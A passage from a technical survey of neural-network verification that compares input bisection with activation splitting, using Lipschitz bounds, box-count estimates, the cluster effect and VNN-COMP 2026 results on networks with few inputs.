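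A designer can also fix the constant before training. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of networks whose layers all have a constant of 1, so that the whole network also has a constant of 1. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) combines Lipschitz networks with branch and bound, cutting each box along its longest edge. Fixing the constant in advance only helps someone who can still choose the network, because a verifier that receives a finished network has to find a constant for it.

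### ReachLipBnB

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses a valid Lipschitz constant and cuts boxes instead of nesting searches. It encloses a network's reachable set, the set of all outputs the network can produce from a box of inputs. For a chosen direction v, the minimum of v · f(x) over the box gives a flat boundary that no output crosses. Separate minimizations in several directions enclose the set in a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent. For each direction, the program first computes a Lipschitz constant L of v · f on the whole input box with LipSDP, which solves a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem. It then runs the Moore–Skelboe algorithm with the midpoint test, but bounds v · f from below on each box by its value at the centre minus ½Lδ instead of by interval arithmetic. It bisects up to 512 boxes at a time, each along its longest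 edge, and stops when the best value found and the lowest bound are less than ε apart.

The Lipschitz constant stays valid on every smaller box, so the algorithm solves only one semidefinite program per direction. The bound depends only on the value at the box's centre and the length of its diagonal, so the natural choice is to cut the longest edge, which shortens the diagonal most.

Entesari and colleagues tested the method on a small controller for a system with two state variables, over five time steps. This required 20 minimizations in total. The table lists running times and the total number of branches.

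| Version | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.99 s, 1,100 | 1.20 s, 4,300 | 1.52 s, 8,800 |
| With refined bounds | 1.06 s, 500 | 1.57 s, 2,300 | 2.38 s, 5,200 |
| Network trained for a lower constant | 0.95 s, 200 | 1.06 s, 1,500 | 1.23 s, 2,900 |

Going from the loosest tolerance to the tightest adds 7,700 branches but only about half a second, or 0.07 milliseconds per branch. Most of the running time therefore doesn't depend on the number of branches, and is presumably spent on the semidefinite programs. The refined bounds bound each box again through smaller pieces, which roughly halves the number of branches, but they make the search slower overall because each branch is so quick that the extra evaluations take more time than they save.

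On the same task, ReachLP, which partitions the input and uses CROWN's linear relaxations, took 0.89 seconds, and ReachSDP, which solves semidefinite programs, took 2.01 seconds. ReachLipBnB is therefore competitive in speed but not clearly faster. Its largest test is a controller for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with six state variables, but three of the starting box's six edges are only 0.0002 long. Entesari and colleagues give no running time for this test. They recommend the method for networks with few inputs and small Lipschitz constants.

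### Lipschitz bounds and linear relaxations on one box

Once the network's Lipschitz constant is known, bounding the output on a new box takes one evaluation of the network. The computation for CROWN's linear relaxations grows with the square of the number of layers, so they are worth using only if they avoid enough bisections to offset the extra computation per box.

Either method can prove a whole box at once. A Lipschitz bound does so when f(c) > ½Lδ. On the earlier toy network f(x) = 5 − |x₁ + x₂|, with both inputs between −2 and 2, the centre value f(c) is 5 and half the diagonal, ½δ, is 2√2. The exact Lipschitz constant is √2, which gives a lower bound of 5 − 4 = 1. This is the true minimum, and Neurify's linear relaxation finds it too. Using the product of the layer norms, 2√2, as the constant gives 5 − 8 = −3, which is no better than naive intervals and doesn't prove the box.

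In general, though, a linear relaxation has two advantages. First, it uses the smaller ranges of the neurons in each box and is exact once they are all stable, whereas with a fixed constant the deduction ½Lδ shrinks only in proportion to the diagonal, even where the network is linear. Second, a relaxation keeps a separate coefficient for each input. Suppose f = 3 + x₁, where x₁ is between −1 and 1, and there is a second input x₂, between −10 and 10, that has no effect. A linear bound gives the exact minimum, 2. The Lipschitz bound is 3 − √101, or about −7, and cutting the longest edge divides x₂ into four parts before the proof succeeds. A separate Lipschitz constant for each input would fix this, because the deduction would then be half the sum of the smears, and the smear of x₂ is zero.

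The shape of the region also matters. A Euclidean constant suits a ball because every point on the surface is equally far from the centre. In an n-dimensional cube, the corners are √n times as far from the centre as the faces are, and the deduction grows by the same factor. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) describes the opposite weakness in linear relaxations, which are tight on boxes but must enclose a ball in a box before relaxing the neurons.

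The measured results depend on how the network was trained. For ordinary ReLU networks, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that linear relaxations and local Lipschitz constants give much better bounds than layer norms. But in Murray's 2026 comparison, which used five image classifiers trained to have small Lipschitz constants, Murray's Lipschitz certifier verified more images than GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxations, on four networks and almost tied on the fifth. It was also more than ten times faster. The regions were Euclidean balls, and both tools had to account for rounding. GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of the networks because of this, even after Murray modified it to subtract less for rounding than soundness requires.

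## How many boxes a proof needs

The time a bisection proof takes is the number of boxes multiplied by the time per box. The number of boxes depends mainly on how many inputs the property lets vary, how much slack it leaves, and how fast the bounding method's error shrinks as boxes get smaller. A few lines of algebra give a worst-case estimate of this number, though the estimate is not a published theorem.

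### The basic count

Let d be the number of varied dimensions, and let the original box have width 1 in each. Suppose that on any cube of width w, the bounding method's lower limit is at most c·wᵖ below the true minimum, where p is the convergence order. Suppose also that f is at least m everywhere, so m is the slack. The lower limit on each cube is then at least m − c·wᵖ, which is positive if w is below (m/c)^(1/p). The number of cubes of this width that fill the original box is about

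N = (1/w)^d = (c/m)^(d/p).

With c = 10 and m = 0.1, the ratio c/m is 100, and the formula gives these counts:

| Varied dimensions | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

Bisection needs more boxes because it can only produce widths of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For five inputs at order 2, it has to cut each side into 16 parts instead of 10, which makes about a million boxes. The verifier also bounds every larger box before cutting it, so it bounds about two million boxes in total.

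ReachLipBnB took about 0.07 milliseconds per branch on its small controller. At that speed, 10⁵ boxes take 7 seconds, 10¹⁰ take eight days and 10²⁰ take more than 200 million years.

The formula also shows how much a tighter bounding method helps. Halving c divides the number of boxes by 2^(d/p). With five inputs at order 1, that is a factor of 32, so the tighter method saves time even if it takes 31 times as long per box. With one input, it saves time only if it takes less than twice as long per box.

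Inputs rarely matter equally, and this can reduce the count enormously. Suppose the slack is still 0.1 and the error is at most

5w₁ + 5w₂ + 0.01(w₃ + w₄ + w₅).

Cutting the box into cubes would again take about 10¹⁰ of them. But the last three inputs add only 0.03 to the error even if the verifier never cuts them. The remaining 0.07 allows widths of 0.007 in the first two inputs, so about 20,400 boxes are enough. The exponent is therefore the number of inputs the verifier has to cut, and a good rule for choosing cuts can keep that number well below d.

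### The missing boxes in ReluVal's convergence proof

The ReluVal paper contains a proof that bisection converges, but its result does not include the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues divide the range of each input into N equal parts and write that splitting the input into N pieces makes the overestimation at least N times smaller. Their formula for the refined bound is a union of N terms, where term i is the interval bound on the box that takes part i of every input.

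These N boxes run diagonally from one corner of the original box to the opposite corner. Covering the whole box takes every combination of parts, or N^d boxes for d inputs. With two inputs and two parts each, the formula includes the lower left and upper right quarters and omits the other two. With five inputs and ten parts each, it includes 10 of the 100,000 boxes.

The function f = x₁ − x₂ on the unit square shows why the omission matters. Its true range is [−1, 1]. On each of ten diagonal boxes, both inputs lie in the same tenth, so interval arithmetic gives [−0.1, 0.1], which is therefore also the union. A verifier that followed the formula literally would accept the false property f > −0.2. The paper's limit on the error, 2L·w(X)/N, still holds, but only because the error is defined as the width of the union minus the width of the true range. Here that is 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, which is below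 any positive limit.

Wang and colleagues take the limit from Moore's theorem, which uses all N^d boxes. Brucker and Stell state their machine-checked version for functions of a single interval, where N^d equals N, so their proof is not affected.

Using the full union repairs the argument, and bisection still finishes after finitely many cuts. The mistake doesn't affect ReluVal itself, because its search keeps both halves of every box it cuts. But convergence is much slower than the printed formula implies. With B boxes in d dimensions, the error bound is 2L·w(X)/B^(1/d), so 100,000 boxes in five dimensions reduce it by a factor of 10, not 100,000. Wang and colleagues write in the later Neurify paper that bisection becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

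### Slack that varies over the box

The basic count assumes that the slack is m everywhere. But f usually comes that close to zero only near its minimum, so the verifier can stop at larger boxes elsewhere.

A verifier can use bisection to prove that f(x) = 2x − x + m, with m > 0, is positive on [0, 1]. On an interval [a, a + w], naive interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of a − w + m, which is w below the true minimum. With m = 0.01, equal pieces would have to be narrower than 0.01, so bisection would produce 128 of them. A verifier that splits only the intervals it can't yet prove finishes with 8. It proves [½, 1], then [¼, ½], then [⅛, ¼], and needs very small pieces only near 0. With m = 0.0001, it finishes with 15 intervals, compared with 16,384 equal pieces.

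We can extend this to more inputs by dividing the region around the minimum into shells, each reaching twice as far out as the one inside it. If the slack at distance r from the minimum is s, boxes there can have width w = (s/c)^(1/p), so the shell holds about (r/w)^d of them.

If the minimum is sharp, f rises linearly with the distance r from it, as m + a·r. At order 1, the boxes can then be about a·r/c wide, so each shell holds about (c/a)^d boxes whatever its radius, and only the number of shells grows as m shrinks. If f instead rises quadratically, as m + a·r², the boxes can only be about a·r²/c wide, so shells closer to the minimum hold more boxes. This increase stops at a distance of √(m/a), where the slack levels off. The table shows how the number of boxes grows as m shrinks.

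| Shape of f near its minimum | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | (1/m)^d | (1/m)^(d/2) |
| Smooth bowl | (1/m)^(d/2) | log(1/m) |
| Sharp | log(1/m) | no growth |

### The cluster effect

Researchers in global optimization have studied the smooth bowl in detail. An optimizer with tolerance ε stops when its lower bound is within ε of the best value found, so ε plays the same role as the slack m. With order-1 bounds, the optimizer is left with many tiny boxes around the minimum that it cannot discard. *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, by Du and Kearfott, explains how many boxes remain.

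Let λ be the smallest curvature of f near its minimum, or more exactly the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. A box of width w that lies n boxes away from the minimum is at least ½λ(nw)² above it. The midpoint test discards the box once this height exceeds the error c·wᵖ. The remaining boxes therefore reach about

n = √(2c/λ) · w^(p/2 − 1)

boxes out in each direction. At order 2, w drops out of the formula. At order 1, each time w falls to a quarter, n doubles.

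Du and Kearfott tested this on (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², using a naive interval formula for order 1 and the centred form for order 2. They counted the boxes left when every box had reached the final width.

| Largest final width allowed | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 119 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 236 | 12 |
| 0.025 | 467 | 14 |
| 0.0125 | 927 | 12 |
| 0.00625 | 1,057 | 11 |

With two inputs, the theory predicts that the order-1 count doubles from each row to the next. It did until the last row, where it rose by only 14%, which Du and Kearfott do not explain. On another function, with two global minima, the order-1 count rose by only 42% in the first step, from 105 to 149, then roughly doubled in each of the other three steps to reach 1,140. The order-2 count stayed between 23 and 35.

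These figures exclude the boxes the optimizer discarded. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) gives total work that grows in proportion to log(1/ε) at order 2, which agrees with the shell argument.

The constant c matters as well as the order. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, bounded the number of boxes needed to cover the region where f is within ε of its minimum. At order 2 the number does not depend on ε, but it depends heavily on how c compares with λ. Their formulas give these upper limits:

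| Error constant c | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 |
| λ/8 to λ/4 | 11 | 21 |
| λ/4 to 3λ/8 | 51 | 201 |
| 4λ | 3,584 | 6,291,456 |

Wechsung and colleagues assume that the minimum lies at the centre of a box. If it lies at a corner where boxes meet, 2^d boxes share it, and an optimizer cannot discard any of them, even with very tight bounds. The survey *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) describes one remedy, in which the optimizer constructs an exclusion region around a minimum, proves that the region contains no other solution, and drops the boxes inside it.

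None of these theorems covers ReLU networks, because they require a positive λ, and a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero between its kinks. Du and Kearfott advise using bounds of at least order 3 when λ is zero, but their advice is meant for smooth functions that are unusually flat at the minimum. The minimum of a ReLU network is often sharp, at a corner of the input box or at a point where several kinks meet. By the shell argument, order-1 bounds are then enough to avoid the cluster effect. *The Cluster Problem in Constrained Global Optimization* similarly gives conditions under which order-1 bounds suffice for optimization with constraints, which include input limits.

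ReachLipBnB's measurements on a controller with two inputs are consistent with this. When the tolerance fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the basic version used eight times as many branches, whereas the expected increase for a smooth bowl with order-1 bounds is a hundredfold. The first tenfold cut added 3,200 branches and the second 4,500, which is closer to logarithmic growth, though this is only one small system.

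A sharp minimum can still require many boxes, because each shell holds about (c/a)^d of them. With five inputs and c ten times the slope a, that is about 100,000 boxes per shell. The minimum may also extend along an edge or a face of the box. If it has k dimensions, the shell argument gives growth of (1/m)^k at order 1.

### Boxes that touch a kink

The basic count also does not account for the fact that a linear relaxation of a ReLU network is exact on any box where no neuron is unstable, however wide the box is. All the error therefore comes from boxes that contain part of a kink (a surface where the value entering some neuron is zero). Naive interval arithmetic, by contrast, has error even where the network is linear.

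The error has order 1 on a box that touches a kink. Neurify's relaxation of a neuron with limits l and u is off by at most −lu/(u − l). For a given range u − l, this bound is largest when l = −u, where it equals a quarter of the range. For a neuron in the first layer, the range is proportional to the width of the box.

We can count how many boxes one such neuron affects. Divide the original box into N parts per side, and group the small boxes into diagonal chains in which each box touches the next at a corner. Choose the direction of the chains so that the value entering the neuron never falls along them. The neuron's range on each box then starts exactly where its range on the previous box ended, so zero lies strictly inside at most one of these ranges. A kink therefore crosses at most one box per chain, and there are N^d − (N − 1)^d chains. For N = 100:

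| Inputs | All boxes | Boxes that one kink can cross | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 199 | 2% |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9.6% |

The exponent in the box count falls from d to d − 1 because the verifier can use much larger boxes away from the kink. This saves about as much as order-2 bounds would with two inputs, but far less with five, where order-2 bounds would reduce the count to 10⁵.

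More unstable neurons create more kinks. In five dimensions, 21 kinks could in principle cross every box in this grid, leaving no saving at that width. But Wang and colleagues observe in the Neurify paper that, for most networks, only a small proportion of the neurons are unstable on a given input range. Even a box that touches a kink needs no further cuts if its slack exceeds the error. Boxes where a kink runs through a region of low slack take the most work.

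### Counting activation patterns

Activation splitting divides the problem at a neuron's kink, so that neuron adds no relaxation error in either of the resulting cases. With k unstable neurons, the verifier has to check all 2^k combinations of states in the worst case. That is only 1,024 combinations for 10 neurons, however small the slack, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

With few inputs, most of these combinations are impossible. Take a single layer of n neurons and let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions into which their kinks can divide a space of d inputs. Suppose we add the last neuron to the other n − 1. Its kink is a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions, and the other kinks cut it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so

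R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients, C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). For example, three lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, so three neurons with two inputs can never show all eight patterns. For one layer of 300 neurons, the limits are:

| Inputs | Possible patterns, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
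| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 300 or more | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |

The ACAS Xu networks have six layers of 50 neurons instead of one layer of 300. Within a region where the states of all earlier neurons are fixed, each neuron in the next layer changes state along a hyperplane, so each layer can divide a region into at most R(50, 5) = 2,369,936 parts. Six layers therefore give at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ activation patterns. This limit is probably very loose, but it is far below 2³⁰⁰.

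Having few inputs therefore helps activation splitting as well as bisection. For one layer of 300 neurons and five inputs, the limit of 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns is close to the 10¹⁰ boxes in the basic count at order 1. The two numbers are close only because c/m was set to 100, and they would be equal at about 115. The number of boxes grows without limit as the slack approaches zero and depends on the neurons only through c, while the number of patterns grows with the number of neurons and does not depend on the slack.

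Neither number predicts how long a real search will take. A verifier can often prove a large box, or a case with only a few neurons fixed, without splitting it further. But activation splitting can also create cases that contain no inputs. A linear program detects these immediately, so each possible pattern adds at most k of them, but a faster bounding method may miss them and keep splitting.

### Why few inputs favor bisection

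The more important difference is how much the neurons' ranges narrow in each subproblem and how long each subproblem takes to bound. With five inputs, cutting every input once makes 32 boxes. In each box, the range of every first-layer neuron is half as wide as before, and Moore's limit on the ranges in later layers also halves. Five activation splits also make up to 32 subproblems, but they settle only five neurons. If 50 were unstable, the other 45 may still have nearly the same ranges as before.

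This advantage disappears quickly as the number of inputs grows. Halving every input's range once produces 2 boxes with one input, 32 with five and over a million with 20. A digit image with 784 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Five activation splits produce at most 32 subproblems, regardless of the number of inputs.

Bisection also makes it easier to refresh the intermediate bounds, since a bounding method needs only the new input limits. After an activation split, the verifier has to use the split constraint to tighten the bounds in the layers up to the split neuron. It can do this by solving two linear programs per neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper, or up to 600 for a network with 300 neurons.

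Bunel and colleagues point out that recomputing every bound tightens the relaxation but can take too much computation. Recomputing the bounds of only some layers may be enough, depending on the problem, and the benefit is not proportional to the number of bounds recomputed. Their verifiers that bisect the input also solve linear programs on every box, so bisection avoids this computation only if it uses a faster bounding method.

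BaBSB, using linear programs, averaged 1.81 seconds per subproblem, about 26,000 times as long as ReachLipBnB took per branch. The two ran on different networks and machines, so the ratio is only a rough guide. By the basic count at order 1, bounds that take 26,000 times as long to compute must be 26,000 times tighter to finish the proof in the same time with one input, but only about 7.6 times tighter with five.

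## Input and activation splitting compared on networks with few inputs

The counts in the last section suggest that bisection should do well on a network with five inputs. This is hard to test because two verifiers that split differently usually also differ in their bounds, their solvers and the machines they ran on. BaB and reluBaB come close to differing only in how they split.

### ACAS Xu with matched bounds

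Bunel and colleagues ran their verifiers on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using one processor core and a limit of two hours per property. BaBSB, which tries every input split and keeps the best, solved 185 of them (98.40%) within one hour. Reluplex, which splits on neurons, solved 149 (79.26%) within two hours, and BaBSB solved that many in about a hundredth of the time.

These two verifiers have very little in common, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the split. The table includes three other verifiers from the same test. The times are averages over 20 of the properties.

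| Verifier | Splits on | Choice of split | Bounds | Seconds per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | input | best of all cuts | triangles, refreshed each time | 1.81 |
| BaB | input | longest edge | triangles, refreshed each time | 2.11 |
| reluBaB | neuron | first unstable neuron | triangles, refreshed each time | 1.69 |
| Reluplex | neuron | neuron repaired most often | looser than triangles | 0.30 |
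| Planet | neuron | no rule | triangles, computed once | 0.0015 |

BaB and reluBaB share their code, linear programming solver and bounds, and differ only in what they split. Both use a simple rule to choose their splits, and they performed almost equally well on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs.

Most of BaBSB's lead must come from elsewhere. Part of it comes from the choice of cut, since BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. The bounds also matter. reluBaB and Planet both split on neurons and use triangle relaxations, but reluBaB recomputes the intermediate bounds for every subproblem. Each subproblem therefore takes about 1,100 times as long, yet reluBaB still did much better than Planet, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the recomputed bounds.

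That second comparison is also flawed. Planet and Reluplex use the GLPK solver, while the other three methods use Gurobi, which may be faster. Planet also found no counterexamples to the false properties, whereas reluBaB looks for them by sampling random points in each subproblem. Some of the gap therefore comes from the search for counterexamples, not from the bounds.

The test also lacked a verifier that combines refreshed bounds with a good rule for choosing neurons. Bunel and colleagues have such a rule in their BaBSR verifier, which estimates how much each neuron split would improve the bound. They left BaBSR out of this test because it uses looser intermediate bounds, a disadvantage on small networks. BaBSB therefore beat a verifier, reluBaB, that splits on the first neuron available, while BaBSB itself chooses its inputs carefully.

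### A smaller network with six inputs

The CollisionDetection networks predict whether two vehicles will collide. They have six inputs and two hidden layers, with 40 and 19 units. Their 500 properties come from a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same, so some are only just true or only just false.

Most verifiers solved every property within about 10 seconds. Planet and Reluplex were among the fastest, although both split on activations and did poorly on ACAS Xu. reluBaB was much slower than the rest, including BaB, so this matched pair favors input bisection here. However, the fastest tools that split on activations did at least as well as any tool that bisects inputs.

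This is probably because the network has so few neurons that Planet can examine many subproblems at 1.5 milliseconds each (its average on ACAS Xu), and computing tight bounds takes more work than it saves.

### Networks built from two identical halves

On another set of small networks, called TwinStream, the two input-splitting verifiers did worst. Bunel and colleagues built each network from two copies of the same random network. Both copies receive the same inputs, and the last layer subtracts one output from the other and adds a positive margin m. The copies cancel, so the final output f always equals m and the property f > 0 is always true. The set has 81 networks, with 5, 10 or 25 inputs and margins of 1, 10 or 100.

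The best method was MIPplanet, which gives every neuron a variable that is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active, then passes the problem to Gurobi's mixed-integer solver. When the solver branches on one of these variables, it splits on an activation.

A network with one neuron per copy shows why bisection struggles. Let both neurons receive the same value z, so that

f = m + max(z, 0) − max(z, 0).

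Suppose z ranges from −r to r on some box. At z = 0, the triangle relaxation allows the first neuron to output 0 and the second to output r/2, so the lower bound is m − r/2. Bisection can prove the property on the box only once r is below 2m. Since the slack is m everywhere, the verifier has to shrink every box that touches the kink z = 0. With d inputs, the number of boxes grows like (1/m)^(d−1).

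Activation splitting needs two subproblems, however small m is. If the first neuron is active, then z ≥ 0, so the second neuron is active too and the two outputs cancel. But two subproblems are enough only if the verifier uses the new constraint to update the second neuron's limits. If those limits stay at −r and r, the bound in both subproblems is still m − r/2, and the verifier must also split the second neuron.

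This fits the ranking among the activation-splitting methods. BaBSR did poorly. Its fast bounds ignore the constraint, and it estimates the benefit of each split as if the other neurons stayed the same, which is very inaccurate when neurons move together. reluBaB did poorly because recomputing all its bounds took too long. BaBSRL, a version of BaBSR that solves linear programs for only one layer after each split, did better than both.

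Bunel and colleagues warn that the TwinStream networks have random weights and so may not represent real networks. Still, a property that compares two similar networks, or one network's outputs on related inputs, could have the same structure.

They also varied the number of inputs, using 27 small networks that decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from between 5 and 784 features extracted from the image. The problems became harder as the number of inputs grew, and the trend was similar for almost all the methods. Adding inputs therefore slows activation splitting too, so a slowdown with more inputs does not by itself show that bisection is the cause.

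### Neurify and ReluVal

The best-known evidence for activation splitting on ACAS Xu is Neurify's speed. Wang and colleagues compared it with their earlier verifier, ReluVal, on fifteen properties. The table shows six of those properties, with times summed over the networks tested.

| Property | ReluVal (seconds) | Neurify (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,603 | 459 | 31.8× |
| 2 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 7.1× |
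| 3 | 19,019 | 601 | 31.7× |
| 8 | 40.4 | 33.2 | 1.2× |
| 11 | 27.9 | 0.62 | 45.0× |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.8× |

Across the fifteen properties, Neurify ran 0.8 to 45 times as fast. The paper reports an average speedup of 20×, but the arithmetic mean of its figures is 15.7 and the geometric mean is 10. The ratio of total times is 9.2, because property 2 alone accounts for 85% of Neurify's time.

The hardware favored ReluVal. Its times match those in the original ReluVal paper, which were measured on a 16-core server, while Neurify ran on 8 cores. Neurify's speedup would probably be larger if both ran on the same machine.

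Neurify probably used activation splitting on at least 37 ACAS Xu properties. Wang and colleagues do not explicitly state which split it used, but their supplement plots the running time on those 37 against the depth of the tree produced by directed constraint refinement, which splits on neurons.

Even so, the speedup can't be credited to the split, because Neurify also has tighter bounds. Separating the two effects would require a third verifier that combines Neurify's relaxation with input bisection. Wang and colleagues built one but report its results only for digit images, which have 784 inputs. In the paper's ACAS Xu section, they attribute Neurify's advantage to its relaxation.

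Later results suggest that they were right. DPNeurifyFV also bisects inputs but computes tighter bounds than ReluVal, and it settled all but two of its 180 ACAS Xu instances in under a minute. Bisection was evidently not what made ReluVal slow, at least on properties 1 to 4.

### Exact geometric methods

Some verifiers track the set of possible values through the network instead of bounding each neuron separately. nnenum represents this set as a star set, which consists of a region defined by linear constraints and a linear map from that region to the neurons' values. Linear layers change only the map. If a neuron is active at some points in the set and inactive at others, an exact calculation has to split the set in two where the neuron's pre-activation value z is 0.

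This is a geometric form of activation splitting, but it never creates an empty case, because the verifier cuts the set only when both sides contain points. nnenum first tries approximations of the set that are faster to compute.

In the 2026 competition, nnenum proved all 139 of the true ACAS Xu instances within the time limit. It found counterexamples for 44 of the 47 false ones and was penalized for an invalid answer on another. Two other tools are also built mainly around star sets. NNV, written in MATLAB, proved 130 of the true instances, and its Python successor, n2v, proved 80. Implementation can evidently matter as much as the kind of split.

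These results don't include Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it entered neither the 2026 competition nor the previous one, so there are no recent times for it on the same hardware.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list six benchmarks in the regular track whose networks all have at most six inputs. The table shows how many instances each tool settled. A dash means the tool has no entry in the results.

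| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 14 |
| Cersyve | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 184 | 183 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
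| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – | – |

Vibecheck was new in 2026 and came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cersyve, LinearizeNN and LSNC-ReLU are about neural controllers, and cGAN uses a network that generates images.

The teams' own descriptions give only a partial answer about which split each tool used:

- PyRAT can bisect inputs on smaller networks, with rules such as ReCIPH, and splits on neurons in larger ReLU networks.
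- CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.
- α,β-CROWN supports both splits, but its description does not say which one it used for each benchmark.
- NeuralSAT searches in the style of a logic solver, which suggests splitting on neuron states, but its description does not rule out input cuts.
- Vibecheck has a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor, but its description does not name the split.

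PyRAT presumably bisected inputs on ACAS Xu, whose networks are among the smallest in the competition. That makes its 186 out of 186 the clearest current evidence that bisection is good enough for this benchmark. It doesn't show that activation splitting would have done worse, because each team submits only the settings it considers best. A fairer test would run α,β-CROWN on the same instances once with each split, with all else equal.

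ACAS Xu has also become so easy that solve rates no longer separate the leading tools. The false instances are especially uninformative because α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in about 0.3 seconds, probably before any splitting. Splitting is still necessary on the true instances. SuperSimple, a baseline that relies on optimized linear bounds and never splits, proved only 54 of the 139.

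SobolBox gave the right answer on every instance of two other benchmarks, TLLVerifyBench and LinearizeNN, without proving that any property holds. It samples the network at many points and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Sampling can cover the box well when there are only two or four inputs, so a perfect score on these benchmarks is weak evidence for either split.

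Problems with few inputs aren't always easy, though. PyRAT found eight counterexamples on LSNC-ReLU but proved none of the 68 true instances. On "isomorphic", a new ACAS Xu benchmark in the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark.

### When bisection has a measured advantage

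Times on individual instances suggest that bisection helps most when the box is large. The table below gives times in seconds for true properties. The rows are labeled in the order of the properties, which the instances appear to follow.

| Instances | PyRAT | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, 45 networks | 1.1–2.8 | 3.3–5.4 | 11.1–30.9 | 2.1–7.8 | 1.0–77.5 |
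| Property 3, 42 networks | 0.8–3.3 | 1.6–5.9 | 11.3–13.1 | 0.2–67.0 | 0.01–2.4 |
| Property 2, hardest network | 13.1 | 18.1 | 43.0 | unsolved | 67.0 |
| Property 2, another network | 25.4 | 8.1 | 14.3 | 29.1 | 67.9 |

On property 3, nnenum was usually faster than PyRAT. The box for this property is narrow in every input, so few neurons are likely to be unstable, and nnenum has little to split. On property 1, whose box leaves both angles unrestricted, nnenum took up to 77.5 seconds, while PyRAT took at most 2.8 seconds.

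The two tools also ran on different hardware. PyRAT used a graphics processor and nnenum used 64 processor threads, although the two machines cost about the same to rent. PyRAT also starts more slowly. The organizers subtract a startup time for each tool, but a difference of a second or less may still come from overhead, so nnenum's lead on property 3 is hard to interpret. The gap on property 1 is too large for startup time to explain, but the graphics processor may account for some of it.

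α,β-CROWN was the fastest of all on the two property 2 instances, at 12.9 and 3.9 seconds. PyRAT came close on the first but took more than six times as long on the second, and on that one NeuralSAT was also faster than PyRAT. Even within one property, then, the ranking of the tools depends on the network.

Large boxes also require tight bounds. Agate, an early-stage verifier by David Shriver, bisects inputs and bounds each box with plain interval arithmetic. It proved 82 of the 84 true instances of properties 3 and 4, but only 3 of the 45 instances of property 1. Its total of 85 on these networks is still more than the 54 proved by SuperSimple, which computes much tighter bounds but does not split.

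Bisection also seems to help when a network has far more neurons than its function needs. In TLLVerifyBench, an extreme case, the networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, both between −2 and 2, and each network is built from at most 64 linear functions. A verifier that bisects the input square works directly on this fairly simple function, while one that splits on neurons also has to handle the size of the network.

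Of the 20 true instances, PyRAT proved all 20 and CORA 19. Among the tools built mainly around star sets, NNV proved 8, nnenum 3 and n2v none. Even Agate proved 6, twice as many as nnenum. However, star sets may take too long to compute on networks this large, whether the verifier splits inputs or activations. NeuralSAT also proved all 20, so if it split on neurons here, activation splitting can handle these networks too.

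The ReluSplitter benchmark could test the effect of extra neurons more directly. Its developers, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrite a network to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function it computes. The inputs and the slack don't change, so any slowdown must come from how the verifier handles the neurons. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 120 instances, NeuralSAT settled 108, and PyRAT settled 94. But the benchmark mixes rewritten ACAS Xu networks with image classifiers and unmodified originals, so these totals don't show whether the extra unstable neurons slow bisection less than activation splitting.

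## Neural controllers and closed-loop properties

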